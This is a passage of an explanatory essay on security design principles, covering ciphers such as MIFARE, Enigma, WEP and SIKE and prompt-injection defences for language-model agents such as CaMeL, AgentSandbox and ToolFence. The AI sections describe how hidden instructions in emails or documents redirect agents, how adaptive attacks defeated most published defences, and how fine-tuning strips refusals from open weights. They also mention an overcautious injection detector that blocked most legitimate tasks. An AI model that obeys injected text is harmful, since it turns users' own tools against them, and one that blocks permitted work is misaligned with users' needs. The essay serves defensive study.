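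**Separation of privilege** applies to AI agents if one deception can't obtain both keys. A user can approve payments that the agent proposes, but *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) notes that users accept the vast majority of such requests. Another language model can hold the second key instead. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and action serves the user's goal. In one benchmark, Task Shield let through 2.07 percent of attacks while the agent completed about 70 percent of its tasks. But if the checking model reads the same hostile text as the agent, the text may fool both, just as one way of reading the disk would expose all seven of Amber's keys.

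**Least common mechanism** applies to the text a model reads. An assistant that keeps a user's private details, old conversations and new emails in one text lets each influence the others. Zhang and colleagues proposed AgentSandbox, in which a permanent agent keeps the user's details and creates a temporary agent for each task. Each temporary agent receives only the details its task needs, and the system discards it afterwards, so hidden instructions can't remain in its memory.

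**Economy of mechanism** does not transfer to the model itself. Nobody can inspect billions of weights line by line, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a rule. They think it may be impossible to build a provable defence on such a component. Designers can still keep the part that enforces the rules small and leave the model out of it. Open design means the same for AI agents as for other systems.

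### What these defences achieve in tests

Zhang and colleagues compared their design with simpler defences on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Testers hide instructions in the data the agent reads, then record how often it carries them out and how often it finishes the user's task. The figures below are averages over the four groups of tasks for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

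| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 84% |
| Repeat the user's request after every action | 27% | 86% |
| Put special marks around the user's request | 28% | 76% |
| Stop if a detector suspects an injection | 7% | 37% |
| Remove the tools that the task doesn't need | 9% | 71% |
| AgentSandbox | 4% | 82% |

(The paper's text says that 58.84 percent of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, but its own results show that this is the share of tasks completed under attack.)

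Removing tools is a crude form of least privilege, and it stopped most of the attacks. But an agent that needs the email tool for its task can still send the wrong email. The detector was overcautious, and the agent using it completed little more than a third of its tasks even when there was no attack.

These tests used one kind of attack and did not adapt it to each defence. An attacker who knows how AgentSandbox works might succeed more than 4 percent of the time. AgentSandbox's rules for sharing data also come partly from language models, so it reduces the risk but offers no guarantee.

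### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) aimed for a guarantee against prompt injection. Its system, CaMeL, builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model can use tools but reads only the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails and documents but can't use tools. It stores its results under labels, which the privileged model can use to have a result displayed or passed on without reading it.

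The DeepMind researchers found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so anyone who can write in the notes may be able to influence which address it returns. The assistant would then carry out the right steps but send the document to the wrong person.

CaMeL therefore keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Willison explains it with a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting:

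1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address. The subject and body of the reminder are already in the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program one step at a time. The privileged model never sees the email.
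3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, which a stranger could have written, so the interpreter marks both as untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. If the policy recognizes the address as a trusted one, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

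The DeepMind researchers call these tags capabilities, but Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use an object.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar example in a formal language. Hidden instructions in the email can't change the subject or body of the message, and the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted. More generally, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can influence which branch of the program the interpreter follows, but can't add a new one. If the program asks the user to approve any bill over £100, a bill can affect whether the user is asked, but it can't make the interpreter delete a file.

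CaMeL combines several of the 1975 principles. The quarantined model has no tools (least privilege), the interpreter checks every action (complete mediation), and an action must be both part of the program and allowed by the policy (separation of privilege). The designers couldn't simplify the models, but people can read the interpreter and the policies line by line. Users still have to trust the privileged model to write a program that does what they meant. Schneier wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) that CaMeL seemed like "an important advance".

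### What CaMeL costs

The first version of the DeepMind paper reported that CaMeL completed 67 percent of AgentDojo's tasks with its guarantees in force. A revised version reported 77 percent, against 84 percent for an undefended system. On the revised figures, CaMeL completes about one-twelfth fewer tasks than the undefended system.

CaMeL is also slow because it makes extra model calls. On a subset of tasks, Li and colleagues measured its runtime overhead at 12.95×, compared with 1.63× for their own system, ToolFence.

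Some tasks don't fit a program written in advance. Li and colleagues give the example of a website that emails the user a code and asks for it on the next page, so the agent has to follow outside instructions to log in. In ToolFence, a model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions writes a list of permissions, including where each detail of an action must come from. If the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, the permission covers only that recipient. Ordinary software checks every action against the list. When a necessary permission is missing, a separate model decides whether to add it.

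Li and colleagues tested their own system, ToolFence, with Alibaba's model Qwen3-max. ToolFence reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 21.2 percent to zero, while the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack fell by 2.0 percentage points. ToolFence gives up part of CaMeL's guarantee because a language model can add permissions while the agent is working, and that model can make mistakes.

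*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper whose patterns all make a similar trade by deliberately preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

Tallam and Miller work for SentinelAI, a company that proposes additions to CaMeL, so they have some interest in finding gaps. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, nevertheless identify several real ones:

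- CaMeL trusts the user's own request. If somebody persuades the user to paste in a harmful instruction, the privileged model will treat it as genuine.
- It doesn't check the text that the user finally reads. A summary of a hostile document may repeat the document's instructions, and the user may follow them.
- Information can leak indirectly, for example through how long a step takes or how often the program repeats it.
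- Somebody has to write a policy for every tool. In a company with hundreds of tools, the policies are likely to become inconsistent.

The quarantined model can also be wrong. A document can still mislead it into producing a false summary, which the interpreter will pass on, correctly tagged as untrusted. The DeepMind researchers wrote that prompt injection was not fully solved. They worried about the work of maintaining policies, and about users who get so many approval requests that they agree to everything.

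Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can be insecure even if every one of them runs CaMeL. When one agent gives work to another, text that the first treats as untrusted data can reach the second as part of its instructions. Lowe's attack had likewise succeeded although Alice and Bob each followed the protocol correctly. To repair this, Peters-Gill and colleagues have agents send instructions and untrusted data to each other separately, and the data keeps its tags.

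They tested the repair on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with the repair. The repaired system completed fewer tasks, though only modestly fewer with the strongest models. None of the tests used security policies, so they measured only whether attackers could change the agents' actions.

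Peters-Gill and colleagues built a working attack on a system of separate CaMeL agents by asking what each agent assumed about the text it received from the others. The score of 0.2 percent would have made such a system look almost safe.

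## Why design for attackers who know how the system works?

Google DeepMind published the design of CaMeL, whose guarantee holds even if attackers know that design. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" included open design among its eight principles in 1975, but the argument for it is almost a century older.

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need to be secret, and that the enemy could get hold of it without causing trouble. This requirement covered the tables, code dictionaries and machines that an army has to hand out to the people who write its messages, but not the key. If too many people carry a system that depends on secrecy, any battle one of them fights in may give it away, even if they are all loyal, so in practice only the top commanders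 can have it. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that people could remember the key without notes and change it whenever they wanted. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget this requirement, although the second depends on it. In a well-run system, two correspondents can replace a stolen key in minutes, but if a spy steals the design, they have to invent another system, build it and deliver it to everyone. Kerckhoffs warned against counting on frequent key changes during a long campaign. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a more general rule from the two requirements, which amounts to Saltzer and Kaashoek's "minimize secrets".

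Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), where he supposed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers must expect the enemy to learn how the system works eventually.

Shannon also showed how to measure how much security a secret design adds. If the enemy doesn't know which of several ciphers produced a message, the choice of cipher is part of the key. An enemy who considers 1,024 designs equally likely has 1,024 times as many possibilities to try, the same as if the designer had published the cipher and made its key ten bits longer. But the extra key bits would be different for each user and easy to change, whereas all users share the secret design, so they all lose that protection once it leaks.

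### The MIFARE Classic card

The MIFARE Classic is a plastic card with a chip that a reader can query by radio. NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors, sold it for public transport and building entry. London's Oyster card used it, and the Netherlands planned to use it for a national ticket, the OV-chipkaart. The card and the reader prove to each other that they know the same key, then encrypt what they send with the CRYPTO1 cipher. NXP kept CRYPTO1 secret for 14 years while it sold over a billion cards.

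The chip contained the cipher only as circuits, with no software to copy. Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008), describe how they read it off the silicon:

1. They dissolved the plastic in acetone, which took about half an hour, and polished away the chip's layers with very fine sandpaper or polishing emulsion.
2. They photographed each of the six layers through an ordinary optical microscope and joined the pictures with software made for panoramas.
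3. The chip had several thousand logic gates, the small circuits that perform operations such as AND, but only about 70 types. The researchers marked one example of each type, and a program found the rest in under ten minutes.
4. They knew that the cipher needed a 48-bit register and a number of gates of a particular type. They found these in one corner of the chip and traced the wires between them, mostly by hand.
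5. The circuit didn't show in what order the key and the card's identity number entered the cipher. They worked this out by changing both and seeing which combinations a reader still accepted.

The team announced its results at a hackers' congress on 28 December 2007, without giving all the details. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands then recovered the cipher without opening a chip. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) describes the device they built for about €40, which imitated a card and recorded how readers responded to numbers they chose. They guessed part of the cipher's structure from another NXP cipher, whose description was already on the internet.

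CRYPTO1 had several weaknesses, including a 48-bit key, which allows only about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. Nohl and colleagues estimated that an array of 64 programmable chips could try them all in under 50 minutes. In 1998 a purpose-built machine had already searched the keys of DES, which has 256 times as many. An attacker who didn't know which of Shannon's 1,024 designs the card used would have needed about five weeks for the same search.

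The random numbers that the card used as nonces were worse, because the card could produce only 65,535 of them, in a fixed order that restarted each time it was switched on. An attacker who timed his requests could get the same number every time. Because of how the cipher mixed the key with the card's identity number, a table of answers computed for one card would also work for all the others. Nohl and colleagues estimated that an attacker with such a table could find a key in minutes.

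Garcia and colleagues could calculate a genuine reader's key in less than a second on ordinary hardware after one or two attempts to log in to it, without a table or a genuine card. They carried out their attacks on the Oyster card and the OV-chipkaart. They cautioned that transport companies also keep central records that may reveal a cloned card, and that nobody yet knew whether those checks were good enough.

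NXP could have avoided some of these mistakes without using more space on the chip. Nohl and colleagues calculated that a 64-bit cipher that also produced better random numbers would have fit in the space taken by CRYPTO1 and its random-number circuit. An outside reviewer could have told the company this before it sold any cards. In slides from 2008, Nohl conceded that obscurity adds security in the short run but said that the lack of peer review hurts later.

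### The court case

Radboud's researchers found their attack on the Mifare Classic chip on 7 March 2008, and the university announced the flaw five days later in *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). NXP went to court to stop them from publishing the details. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008), the company argued that the article would make it easy for criminals to break into security systems and travel fraudulently.

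On 18 July the court in Arnhem refused to block the article. UVA Security Research Group's *NXP Lawsuit* (2008) quotes the court's test that limits on free speech require an "urgent and obvious threat to society". Silicon Semiconductor reported that the judge also held that NXP's losses came from making and selling a flawed chip, not from the article.

DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008) reported that an NXP director, Fred Rausch, complained that the article would appear before the company had time to take extra security measures. His complaint was reasonable, because nobody could update the cards already in people's wallets. But the researchers waited until October to publish the full attack, seven months after they found it, and Nohl's team had shown that anyone with a microscope and some patience could recover the cipher. An injunction would have delayed less capable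 attackers without making the cards more secure.

### When openness helps both sides equally

The card shows that a secret design can hide bad work, but it doesn't show that every system is safer when attackers can read its design. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson examined that claim with a model from the study of software reliability. He concluded that, under quite reasonable assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find affects attackers and defenders equally.

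The model starts with a program that contains many bugs, some easy to trigger and some very rare. Testers run it for *t* hours and fix every bug they meet. A bug that shows up with probability *p* in each hour is still there after *t* hours with probability about e^(−pt), so it adds p × e^(−pt) to the rate at which the program still fails. That amount is largest when *p* = 1/*t*, and is then about 0.37/*t*. Testers have almost certainly removed the commoner bugs, and the rarer ones hardly ever appear. If the bugs are spread widely over all degrees of rarity, about the same number are near the peak at any time, and the total is roughly

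failure rate after *t* hours ≈ K/*t*,

where K is a constant that depends on how many bugs the program began with. Ten times as much testing therefore makes failures only ten times rarer.

If hiding the source code (the text that programmers write) makes an hour of searching a fifth as productive, the attacker finds flaws five times more slowly. But the testers have also removed fewer flaws, and the two effects cancel. In the table, K is 10 and testing totals 100,000 hours. The last column differs only in assuming that the company's own staff, who can read the code anyway, do half of the testing.

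| | Open code | Closed code | Closed code, half the testing in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, counted in open-code hours | 100,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Open-code hours needed to find one more flaw | 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Hours the attacker actually spends | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

The symmetry between attackers and defenders fails if the defenders have in-house testers, because hiding the code then slows the attackers more, which favours secrecy. It also fails if publication attracts skilled reviewers who would otherwise never have looked, which favours openness, or if the defenders can't repair what they find, as with cards already in use. The formula also describes a large population of ordinary bugs, so it doesn't cover a flaw like CRYPTO1's 48-bit key, which anybody who read the specification could have seen was too short.

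In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) recalled that his theorem caused consternation because people took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The theorem is more useful as a list of assumptions to check. Someone who thinks openness favours attackers or defenders should be able to say which assumption fails.

### When secrecy helps

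Security specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The two slogans can't both be true everywhere, and in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire asked what makes each of them right. His model rates each factor only as high or low. *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, picks out one factor, L, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

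Secrecy protects a night watchman's route around a warehouse much better than it protected NXP's transit card. A burglar gets few chances to study the route, may go to prison after one mistake, and has little time to tell other burglars. The watchman can also take a different route tomorrow. A secret route is therefore worth having. But somebody who wants to break a transit card can buy one, experiment on it at home a million times without anyone noticing, and publish the result for everyone else, and the operator can't change the card.

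Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's claim that there is no necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel (2004) pointed out that people can tell whether somebody has stolen their chair but often can't tell whether somebody has hacked their computer. He is right, but Swire's model can account for this, since an attacker nobody notices can try more often and learn more. This difference explains why secrecy usually works worse for software than for warehouses.

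Companies also have competitive reasons for secrecy, such as keeping a trade secret from rivals. Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* separates these from security reasons. A vendor that says it hides a design for safety may mainly want to protect its market.

### Open code that nobody examined

Supporters of open-source software are fond of a maxim by the programmer Eric Raymond, which Anderson quotes as "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". In April 2014 the Heartbleed bug showed that people may be free to read code and still not examine it.

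The bug was in OpenSSL, a free library that much of the web used to encrypt its traffic. One feature, the heartbeat, let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short piece of text and stating its length. The other computer sent the text back. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length matched the text. An attacker could send one letter, state a length of 64,000, and receive the letter followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This could include passwords and the server's secret key.

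The faulty code was public for about two years before researchers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found the flaw. Netcraft, which surveys web servers, estimated that about half a million trusted websites were vulnerable. Yet the OpenSSL project had only one full-time developer, and its foundation said it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. In Anderson's formula, *t* is the number of hours of testing, and publishing code does not add any by itself. The flaws that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg and OpenBSD had been in public code for even longer.

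Heartbleed also supports Kerckhoffs's third requirement. A website could replace its key once it had installed the corrected library, whereas a transit system that used MIFARE Classic had to replace its cards.

### AI models

A company that develops a language model can publish the model's weights, so that anyone can run it, or keep them on its own servers and sell access. The company can also publish or withhold its safeguards, such as the filters that block dangerous requests.

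Weights make a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because a company can't replace a stolen set without training another model. But publishing them gives people the working system as well as its design. People who download the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer can't repair or recall their copies, so the assumption in Anderson's model that defenders fix what they find doesn't hold.

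One response is to build safeguards that still work when the attacker has full access to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons from a model's training data, so that the model never learned it. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. It could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the method doesn't protect against a user who can find that information with a search engine.

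For models on a company's own servers, some of Swire's factors favor secrecy and others weigh against it. The company can watch for attacks, close accounts and change its filters within hours, which makes secrecy more useful than it was to NXP. But attackers can easily make many attempts and share what works.

A company should test its safeguards as if attackers knew them, even if it doesn't publish them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and against prompts that get a model to break its rules. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

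## Why can designers not judge the security of their own schemes?

Anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can create a cipher that he himself can't break. The writer Cory Doctorow named this observation Schneier's law in 2004, but the idea is much older, as Schneier pointed out in *Schneier's Law*. In 1864, the mathematician Charles Babbage remarked that people strongly believe they can make an unbreakable cipher, and he thought the cleverest believed it most. The inventors of the language-model defences that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second* had the same difficulty judging their own schemes.

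As a student in the early 1970s, Phil Zimmermann, who later wrote the email encryption program PGP, devised a scheme that added a stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message. Such numbers look random, but a computer calculates them from a starting value, so the receiver can calculate the same ones and subtract them. Zimmermann (1991), in *Beware of Snake Oil*, recalled thinking that the scheme was brilliant and that even a government intelligence agency couldn't crack it. Years later he found it in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise for students learning to break ciphers.

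Schneier's *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis* describes a client who insisted on designing his own cipher although he had no training. The client said he was a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's company broke the cipher in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the new version in two days.

### What a designer's own tests can prove

A cipher is secure only if every practical attack on it fails. Its designer can try only the attacks he thinks of, and an opponent needs just one that the designer missed.

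A designer's tests of his own cipher are also less informative than a stranger's. He built it to resist the attacks he knew about, so those attacks will fail whether or not the cipher is secure. When testing it, he will probably overlook the same attacks he overlooked when designing it.

Suppose that 10 of 100 new ciphers are sound, and that each designer has already repaired every flaw he can find. None of the designers can break his own cipher, so their failure doesn't help identify the sound ones. An outside team then examines all 100 and breaks 90 percent of the unsound ones. Of the 19 ciphers left, 10 are sound, so a cipher that survives has a 53 percent chance of being sound. If it also survives a second, equally good team whose oversights are unrelated to the first team's, the chance rises to about 92 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why an outsider's failed attack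 is stronger evidence of security than the designer's.

### A cipher that is easy to invent

Many beginners invent a cipher based on XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. XOR is convenient because applying the same key twice restores the original message.

You can try it by hand by numbering the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, using 0 for a space, and writing each number in five bits. The inventor picks a key word, WOLF, and repeats it under the message. Suppose W falls under a D. D is 4, or 00100, and W is 23, or 10111. Writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match gives 10011, or 19.

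| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | D | E | A | R | space | A | N | N | space | R | U | N |
| Key | W | O | L | F | W | O | L | F | W | O | L | F |
| Number sent | 19 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 23 | 29 | 25 | 8 |

The inventor has some reason to be pleased. The two Ns in ANN have become 2 and 8, so an eavesdropper can't just assume that the most common number stands for a common letter. If the inventor worries that somebody will try every four-letter key, he can choose a 20-letter key. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ of those, and a computer testing a billion a second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all.

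An eavesdropper who sees only the bottom row can read the message in three steps:

1. She notices that 23 appears at positions 5 and 9, and 8 at positions 8 and 12. Both pairs are four places apart, which suggests that the key repeats every four letters.
2. She guesses that the message begins with DEAR. Applying XOR to those letters and the first four numbers gives 23, 15, 12 and 6, which spell WOLF.
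3. She repeats WOLF under the remaining numbers and reads "ANN RUN".

The inventor noticed that XORing the ciphertext with the key recovers the message, but missed that XORing it with the message recovers the key. He counted the possible keys correctly, but their number doesn't protect the scheme, because an attacker who knows a message and its ciphertext can compute the key without searching for it.

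If the key is longer, she just needs a longer message. With a key of 20 letters, every twentieth character is encrypted with the same key letter. The most common number among those characters probably stands for a space, and since a space is 0, that number is the key letter itself.

Shannon proved that nobody can break this cipher if the key is random, is as long as the message, and is never reused. But the two correspondents must then share a secret key as long as all their messages combined. Schemes like Zimmermann's try to avoid this by stretching a short key into a long stream, so their security depends on how they generate the stream and whether they ever reuse it.

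### Enigma's reflector

Professionals with far more at stake have also been overconfident. The German armed forces used the Enigma machine before and during the Second World War. Each key press sent a current through a set of rotors, wired wheels that scrambled the alphabet and moved as the operator typed. A reflector then sent the current back through the rotors by a different route, and a lamp lit to show the encrypted letter.

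Enigma's reflector let operators encrypt and decrypt with the same settings. It also meant that no letter ever encrypted to itself, because the current could never return along the wire it came in on. This may look like a strength in a cipher machine. The German army's version had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ possible settings. When the German navy investigated suspicious losses during the war, it repeatedly concluded that the cipher was secure.

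The reflector prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, and codebreakers used this to find where a guessed phrase occurred in a message. Suppose they expect the word WETTER ("weather") and check whether HXTQOL could be its encryption. The third letter of both is T, so WETTER can't be there, and they move it along the message and try again.

If the phrase is in the wrong place, each of its letters has about a 1 in 26 chance of matching the letter above it. The chance that a 20-letter phrase gets through without a match is

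(25/26)²⁰ ≈ 0.46,

so about 54 percent of wrong positions clash, and the codebreakers can discard them without knowing anything about the settings. In a message of 200 letters, the phrase could start in 181 places, and about 83 would remain. A 40-letter phrase would rule out 79 percent of the wrong ones.

British codebreakers then used bombes, electromechanical machines that searched for rotor settings consistent with the guessed phrase. They guessed phrases from routine messages, such as weather reports and notes that there was nothing to report. Those phrases served the same purpose as DEAR in the letter to Ann.

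The reflector was only one cause of Enigma's failure. Polish mathematicians first broke the military machine in 1932 by exploiting the way operators told each other their settings. But the designers had used a reflector that created a regularity in every message, and they thought this regularity was harmless.

### WEP's packet numbers

The first Wi-Fi standard, in 1997, included an encryption scheme called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP). Like Zimmermann's cipher, it stretched a key into a pseudorandom stream and combined the stream with the data, in this case by XOR. Its designers knew not to use the same stream for two packets. An eavesdropper who XORs two packets encrypted with the same stream cancels the stream out, and if she knows the contents of one, she can read the other.

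WEP attached an unencrypted 24-bit number to each packet and mixed it with the network's key to vary the keystream. There are about 16.8 million such numbers, which seems like plenty.

It would be plenty if the only danger were running out. But if the sender picks the numbers at random, a repeat comes much sooner, for the same reason that a group of 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday. Each new packet can match any of the earlier ones, so the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of packets. After *n* packets, the chance that all the numbers are still different is approximately

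e^(−n² ÷ (2 × 2²⁴)).

The probability that *n* packets all have different random 24-bit values falls to one half when *n* is about 1.18 × √(2²⁴), or roughly 4,800. A network sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits a second sends that many in about five seconds.

Counting up from zero would delay the first repeat until about five hours in. But some network cards restarted from zero whenever they were switched on, so the low numbers kept repeating, and the standard didn't require senders to change the number at all.

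Cryptographers published their main criticisms of WEP in 2000 and 2001, when wireless cards that used it were already on sale. One attack recovered the key by exploiting the way WEP combined it with the packet number. By 2007, researchers could recover the key in under a minute. Anyone could obtain WEP's specification, unlike the design of NXP's transit card, but few people qualified to break it had examined it before manufacturers built it into their products.

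### Years of public attack

Since designers can't reliably judge the security of their own schemes, cryptographers publish their designs, invite other specialists to attack them, and wait to see whether the attacks succeed. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, compared choosing a new cipher over a well-tested one to prescribing tortilla-chip powder instead of a proven antibiotic because the powder might work.

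The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organizes this waiting as public contests. A large quantum computer could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers, and would break most public-key encryption now in use. NIST began its largest contest in December 2016 to find replacements, and in 2017 it posted 69 complete submissions.

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) counted how many designs had been broken by November 2023. He counted a design as broken if a published attack on its smallest version took less work than trying every key of AES-128, which has a 128-bit key. When it was unclear whether an attack was fast enough, he counted the design as unbroken.

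| Group of designs | Number | Known to be broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All complete submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round of review | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Of those 48, the ones NIST kept | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Of those 48, the ones NIST dropped | 20 | 2 (10%) |

One attack on the signature scheme WalnutDSA forged signatures in under a second, and an attack on another design let an attacker read a message faster than its intended recipient could. Bernstein isn't a neutral observer, since he co-designed some of the submissions and often criticises NIST, but he names the attack behind every failure, so others can check them.

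The last two rows look bad for NIST, but they are too little evidence to show that it judged badly. Bernstein calculated that choosing 28 of the 48 designs at random would have done this badly less than one time in a hundred. He suggested that NIST might have preferred fast designs to safe ones, or that its choices attracted more attackers. However, his calculation assumes that designs fail independently, and he conceded that they don't. Four of the ten failed designs used similar mathematics and failed together, and one attack broke two more that were sister designs, so the ten failures came from only six separate discoveries.

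The overall rate is harder to explain away. A quarter of the 48 designs in the second row failed even after surviving about a year of public attack.

### How SIKE fell

Another of NIST's choices, SIKE, lasted much longer. It reached the fourth round of the contest in July 2022, eleven years after David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the method behind it. As Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* explains, the method uses an enormous network whose points are elliptic curves, mathematical objects also used in much of today's encryption. Alice and Bob start at the same point, and each takes a secret walk and publishes where it ends. Each then repeats the same kind of walk from the other's endpoint, and both arrive at the same place, which gives them a shared key. For this to work, they also have to publish some extra information about their walks.

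At the end of that month, Castryck and Decru, in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, showed how to use the extra information to retrace Bob's walk. In the smallest version of SIKE, his key amounts to 137 choices among three options, or about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possibilities, which is too many to try. But Castryck and Decru found a test that lets an eavesdropper check a guess about the first few choices without knowing the rest. She can therefore find the key a piece at a time, like a thief opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. The basic form of the attack needs only about 300 tests.

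Their program took about 62 minutes on a single processor core to break the smallest version of SIKE and 20 hours and 37 minutes to break the largest. Other researchers soon cut the time for the smallest version to about ten minutes. NIST's page on the contest now includes a statement from the SIKE team that the scheme is insecure and nobody should use it.

The test came from a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before Jao and De Feo proposed their method. Decru had set out to build on the method rather than break it. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that once he and Decru saw what the theorem implied, the attack took one or two days. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and worked on the kind of surface that Kani's theorem describes, said "shame on me" for not having thought of it.

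The specialists who studied SIKE for 11 years mostly used similar tools and probably shared many oversights, so each additional year without a successful attack added less assurance than one might expect.

### What to do when waiting is not enough

NIST responded to this risk by standardizing schemes that depend on different mathematics. Its main choice for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In March 2025 it selected a second scheme, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025) explain in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* that NIST didn't want a single breakthrough to leave it with no usable standard.

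Bernstein wants users to run ML-KEM together with the older elliptic-curve encryption, so that an attacker has to break both. He argued for this in the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), while members of an internet standards body were debating whether to endorse ML-KEM by itself. A supporter of ML-KEM had written that the risk wasn't severe, because no known attack that exploited the special structure of its lattices beat the general methods. Bernstein replied that a February 2026 paper claims such an attack, and that the general methods also keep improving, with two more speed-ups published in late 2025. In 2010, researchers proposed lattices of dimension 256 and estimated that breaking them would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Nobody believes that estimate now, and later schemes use much larger lattices.

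Each of the recent papers claims to save an attacker only a few bits, roughly a factor of ten, which is no practical threat to ML-KEM. Bernstein's better argument is that a month before SIKE was broken, its supporters could also have said that nobody knew a practical attack. His proposal to combine ML-KEM with elliptic-curve encryption adds code and therefore more places for bugs, but programmers have used elliptic-curve encryption for years, and the two schemes would probably fail for different reasons. A large quantum computer would break elliptic-curve encryption, so the combination would then depend on ML-KEM alone.

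### Do people remember only the failures?

Enigma, WEP and SIKE are remembered because they failed, so they can't show how often designers are wrong to trust their own work. Bernstein's count avoids this problem because he included every complete submission from a list that NIST published before anyone knew which ones would fail. He also cites an earlier estimate, based on the 15 candidates in the AES competition, that about a third of new ciphers fail publicly within a year. New post-quantum designs may be riskier than most because the field is young, so neither figure applies directly to the ciphers people use every day.

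Some ciphers have held up very well. The Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen designed the cipher that NIST chose as AES in 2000. Although it has been one of the most attractive targets in cryptography ever since, the best published attack on the full AES-128 is only about four times faster than trying every key. Even with that attack, a billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need about three trillion years.

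The success of AES doesn't contradict Schneier's law, which is about what designers can know, not how often they are right. Daemen and Rijmen couldn't break their own cipher in 1998, but most of the losing designers couldn't break theirs either. The difference between the designs became visible only after other people attacked them all.

The older cipher DES is a better counterexample. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new way of attacking ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. IBM's designers later revealed that they had known about the technique in the 1970s, strengthened DES against it and kept quiet. They could judge their cipher better than anyone in the public debate. But they had learned to do so by attacking ciphers, and outsiders had no way to tell that their confidence was better justified than other designers'.

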